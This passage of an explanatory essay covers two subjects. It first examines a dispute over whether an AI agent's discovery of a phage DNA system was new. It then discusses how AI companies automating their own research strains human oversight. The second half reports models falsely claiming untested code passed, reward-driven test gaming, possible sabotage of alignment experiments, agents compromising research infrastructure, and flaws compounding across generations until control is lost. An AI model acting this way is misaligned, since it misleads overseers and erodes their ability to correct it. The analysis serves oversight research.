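The comparison with CRISPR is based on the layout. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to study ART but weak evidence about what it does, because the sample is small and biologists are more likely to have worked out systems that turned out to be useful. ART also lacks the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby.

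### Is it new?

Whether ART is new depends on which part of it people mean. Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways. Anthropic claims that Claude appears to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team already knew about the enzymes. Bot Mutiny relays his account from The New York Times. He says he came across them in jumbo phages in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had also known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published any of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also told the newspaper that many researchers knew about these systems.

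Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any *published* work describing ART, which is compatible with Mestre's account. An agent that searches the literature can't find unpublished results in other laboratories' notebooks. Even if Mestre's team had published, a search for "array-associated reverse transcriptases" could have missed the paper, because the team called them "jumbotrons".

Specialists can fill part of this gap, because they hear about work at conferences and from colleagues. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, read Anthropic's paper before the announcement and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but that isn't a judgement about who saw it first. Asking several people who study phage reverse transcriptases might have revealed the Copenhagen work. But it would also have meant telling possible competitors about an unpublished result, which is one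 reason laboratories often don't ask.

Mestre's team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he also worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team typed. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

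By 8 October Mestre had told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He called the two results "essentially the same finding" and thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account of an autonomous discovery implied. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

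The session records give some support to Anthropic. Yoon and colleagues say the records show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly, which an agent could do without having heard of jumbotrons. But the records can't rule out that something from Claude's training made that stretch of DNA seem worth reading.

Mestre and Anthropic hold the evidence for different parts of the dispute. Mestre could show dated files to a neutral biologist, who could compare them with Anthropic's report. That would settle whether his team knew first, but not whether its work had reached the model. Only Anthropic can search its training data, so an outsider would need its permission to check the denial. Researchers who expect such disputes can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a draft, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove that the draft existed when the code was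 published.

A narrower announcement would have avoided part of the argument. The A-Lab team later explained that its "novel" materials were new to its own prediction platform. Other people can check the claim "We found no published description of this array", but if the array is called "novel", they have to guess whom it is new to.

### Does it matter?

Many critics accept that the pattern is real but object to the word "discovery". The biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

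CRISPR's history supports Harrington. Researchers in Japan described its repeats in 1987, but experiments did not show that the system protects bacteria from phages until 2007, and gene editing with it came several years later. The history also shows why noticing matters, since someone had to see the repeats before anyone could study their function.

An expert who is shown the right stretch of DNA may spot the array in seconds, but finding that stretch among 200,000 enzyme clusters is a much larger job. MIT Technology Review describes narrowing the search in this way as legitimate scientific work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

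Only experiments can show what ART does. Biologists could disable the enzyme, the partner gene and the array in turn and see whether the phage still infects bacteria normally. They could also purify the enzyme and test whether it copies the short RNAs into DNA. Agents can suggest such tests and help interpret them, but Amodei has said Claude does not currently run the laboratory equipment. Anthropic's scientists posted their paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October. When Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, it still described ART's function as unknown.

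Even if researchers knew what ART does, they might still disagree about how much it matters. A virologist might value it for explaining how jumbo phages infect bacteria, while a biotechnology company might care only if it can become a tool. Over the years, other scientists will decide how important it is by using the result or ignoring it.

Someone has to decide which reports deserve experiments. If a laboratory could investigate two systems a year, the 19 reports from less than a day of searching would take it nearly a decade. People make that choice largely from what the agents wrote, and one agent called the DNA beside the ART gene "spectacular". Scientists would have a better basis for choosing if each report also listed the most likely mundane explanations for its finding and the cheapest experiment that could confirm one of them.

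## AI companies that automate their own research

When an AI company automates its own research, each round produces a new AI system that does much of the work in the next round. That system writes training code, produces and grades training examples, and helps test its successor, so a flaw can pass from one system to the next. By contrast, a mistaken report about phage DNA could waste months of laboratory work, but it would not change the agents that wrote it.

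A model may habitually report that its code passed a test it never ran. If a company uses that model to grade training examples, the model may give high marks to answers that make the same false claim, and the next model will learn from those answers and then grade examples for its successor. Errors in an objective can spread in a similar way. Rewarding a model for passing tests may teach it to pass them by any available means, and the company may later ask that model to write the tests.

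Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had already produced alignment training data for a slightly stronger model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether oversight keeps up with this kind of work. The accompanying post of the same name adds that an AI system could cause harm deliberately, for example by sabotaging alignment experiments.

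Even a small risk in each generation adds up. If each new model has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw that every check misses, and nobody ever removes it, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In practice people find and fix some flaws later, but faster research gives them less time to do so before the next generation starts.

### How Anthropic estimated Claude's share

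In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

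1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude evaluator rated how automated the work was.

The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Led" is the level just below AL5, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

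The 26% therefore does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research. An agent can lead an investigation into why a training run crashed even if a person decided to start the run. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much depends on each task. Deciding which model to train next may be a tiny part of the company's work and still determine most of the rest.

The figure also calls for caution because Claude did the rating and could have inflated it by overrating its own contribution. The rise since February is better evidence than the level if Claude made similar mistakes in both months. People could measure the bias by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

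Anthropic's figures for code show the same trend. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, the share passed 90% in September, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing. In June, when output was 8 times the 2024 level, Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain because it measured quantity, not quality.

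### Which decisions people still make

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Until June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

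OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, measured in tokens. But a decision can take very few tokens. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code and one sentence recommending which project to drop, almost all its output counts as building, even though the recommendation may matter more.

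Agents also still needed help. In the previous six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers were still following the work closely enough to correct it.

The best evidence that people had real authority comes from a security failure. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In August, OpenAI added further restrictions after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about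 85% of what this freed, so restricting one kind of training barely reduced the total.

At Anthropic, people mostly supply the goals, and the company says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a wider analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In these sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

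Less is public about Google. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of the company's new code, but that figure doesn't show who sets the research agenda. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the training of language models, an early case of AI helping to build AI in which people could still supply the evaluator.

AI systems already make some judgements about success that people used to make. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether a coding session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose. The companies use these judgements to compile statistics about the agents, not to decide whether to release a model. But managers may rely on such statistics when they decide how much more work to delegate, so an error by the judge could affect a human decision.

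### What happened when Epoch AI tested models on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs by giving them tasks from its own work and grading them by the standards it applies to employees. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as employees do. Grading this work takes more effort than scoring an ordinary benchmark, whose answers are usually easy to check.

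By November the best score was much higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. But none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

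In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The last weakness matters for oversight because people who can't read all of an agent's work depend on its summary. If the summary leaves out a result that should have changed the plan, a manager may approve the next step without knowing there was a decision to make.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A company that used such a model to choose between two training methods might pick the worse one when the better one came from a person. The same preference could affect how a model grades a successor that writes and reasons similarly.

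Epoch AI's work differs from building a frontier model, and a few tasks cannot represent even one organisation's work very precisely. Companies may also have stronger models in-house. But the test measured judgement that benchmarks with clear answers mostly leave out, and AI companies need that judgement when they decide what to research.

### Reviewers who can only say yes

The people who built Atria Dawn with the help of agents chose most of its goals and methods themselves, but *Atria Dawn* warns that people may become "reviewers who can only say 'yes'". Each decision rests on a growing chain of agent work that one person cannot inspect closely. People can also ask only for what they know enough to imagine, so they may have no alternative to offer when an agent proposes something beyond their knowledge.

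The project's records do not show that this has happened yet. Participants said people made the final choice in 81.9% of decisions about acceptance criteria (what a result had to achieve). Agents proposed the option in only 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope, compared with 55.4% for methods and parameters. Reviewers requested or made substantial changes to 56.5% of the agents' main outputs but rejected only 1.0% outright.

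A reviewer who sends back more than half of the work does more than approve it. But agents made about three quarters of those revisions after human feedback, and someone then had to judge the new version. The figures are also self-reported, and participants may remember their decisions as more independent than they were.

Many researchers gave up some control for convenience by running agents in modes that skip permission requests, because a long run would otherwise stop and wait for an answer. Nobody had worked out which permissions the agents should have. A team could avoid this by deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as changing an evaluator or starting a large training run.

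### The arithmetic of review

Review becomes harder when each engineer produces much more. If an engineer's colleagues spend R hours a week reviewing n code changes, each change gets R/n hours. If the number of changes grows by a factor of m and the review hours stay the same, each change gets R/(m × n) hours.

The table starts with ten changes and ten hours of review a week, and assumes that the size of each change stays constant as the number of changes grows.

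| Output compared with 2024 | Changes per week | Time per change with 10 hours of review | Time per change with 40 hours of review | Hours needed to spend one hour on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 10 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 |
| 8 times | 80 | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 80 |
| 45 times | 450 | 80 seconds | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 450 |

At 45 times the output, even a colleague who does nothing but review has just over five minutes for each change. Spending an hour on each would take more than 11 full-time reviewers per engineer. Some of the extra code is probably routine and needs little attention, but a reviewer has to look at a change to know that, or trust a tool to identify it. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had already become a bottleneck.

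Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the tool is useful. But if code volume rises 45 times and human reviewers miss bugs at the same rate per line, a tool that catches a third of the missed bugs still leaves 30 times as many as before. It would have to catch nearly 98% to keep the number at its old level. Newer models may catch more bugs and write code with fewer of them, but less human attention per change tends to let more through.

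IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further checks and send the 50 or so highest-priority ones, about one in 2,000, to people. A separate system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked more than 20,000 actions, about 0.002% of the more than a billion it checked.

People depend heavily on how the software ranks the transcripts, and could test the ranking by also reading a random sample of the ones they would otherwise skip.

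### Is it enough to keep the goals and the tests?

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof even though nobody read all 17 million lines of it. AI companies might similarly hope that if people choose the objectives and control the tests, agents could write nearly everything else.

People can check the results of some AI engineering work without following every change. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. A person can see whether the new code is faster and passes the checks without understanding each edit. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

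To decide whether a new model is safe to build on, people have to combine the results of many imperfect tests, a task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. If AI agents also write those tests, people may keep the right to approve a model but lose an independent reason to believe it is safe.

The reply also assumes that people will keep setting the direction, but companies may have good reasons to delegate more of it. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. A Claude judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

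These were choices about the next step within a set problem, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can choose a research agenda. Anthropic still thinks "research taste" may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. It also argues that progress could speed up even if AI lacks that skill, since most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A company could then move very fast while people made only a few decisions, each with larger consequences than before.

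Some of the goals and tests have to come from outside the loop if they are to protect people. A test is more likely to reveal an inherited flaw if the flawed model did not help write it. A company could run the same held-out tests, written by people, on every generation of its models. It could also use another developer's model to repeat the checks, although models from different companies share some weaknesses.

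### How much outsiders can check

Outside evaluators can provide some of that independence. In 2026, the AI evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

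Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing, which is more than an outsider usually gets to do.

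The assessment bears on a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the answer depends on which analysis one trusts. Anthropic makes the official judgement, and it would also face the consequences of crossing the threshold.

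METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all evidence about automated AI research depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could then compare the company's summaries with the underlying records, including the transcripts that no human reviewer sees.
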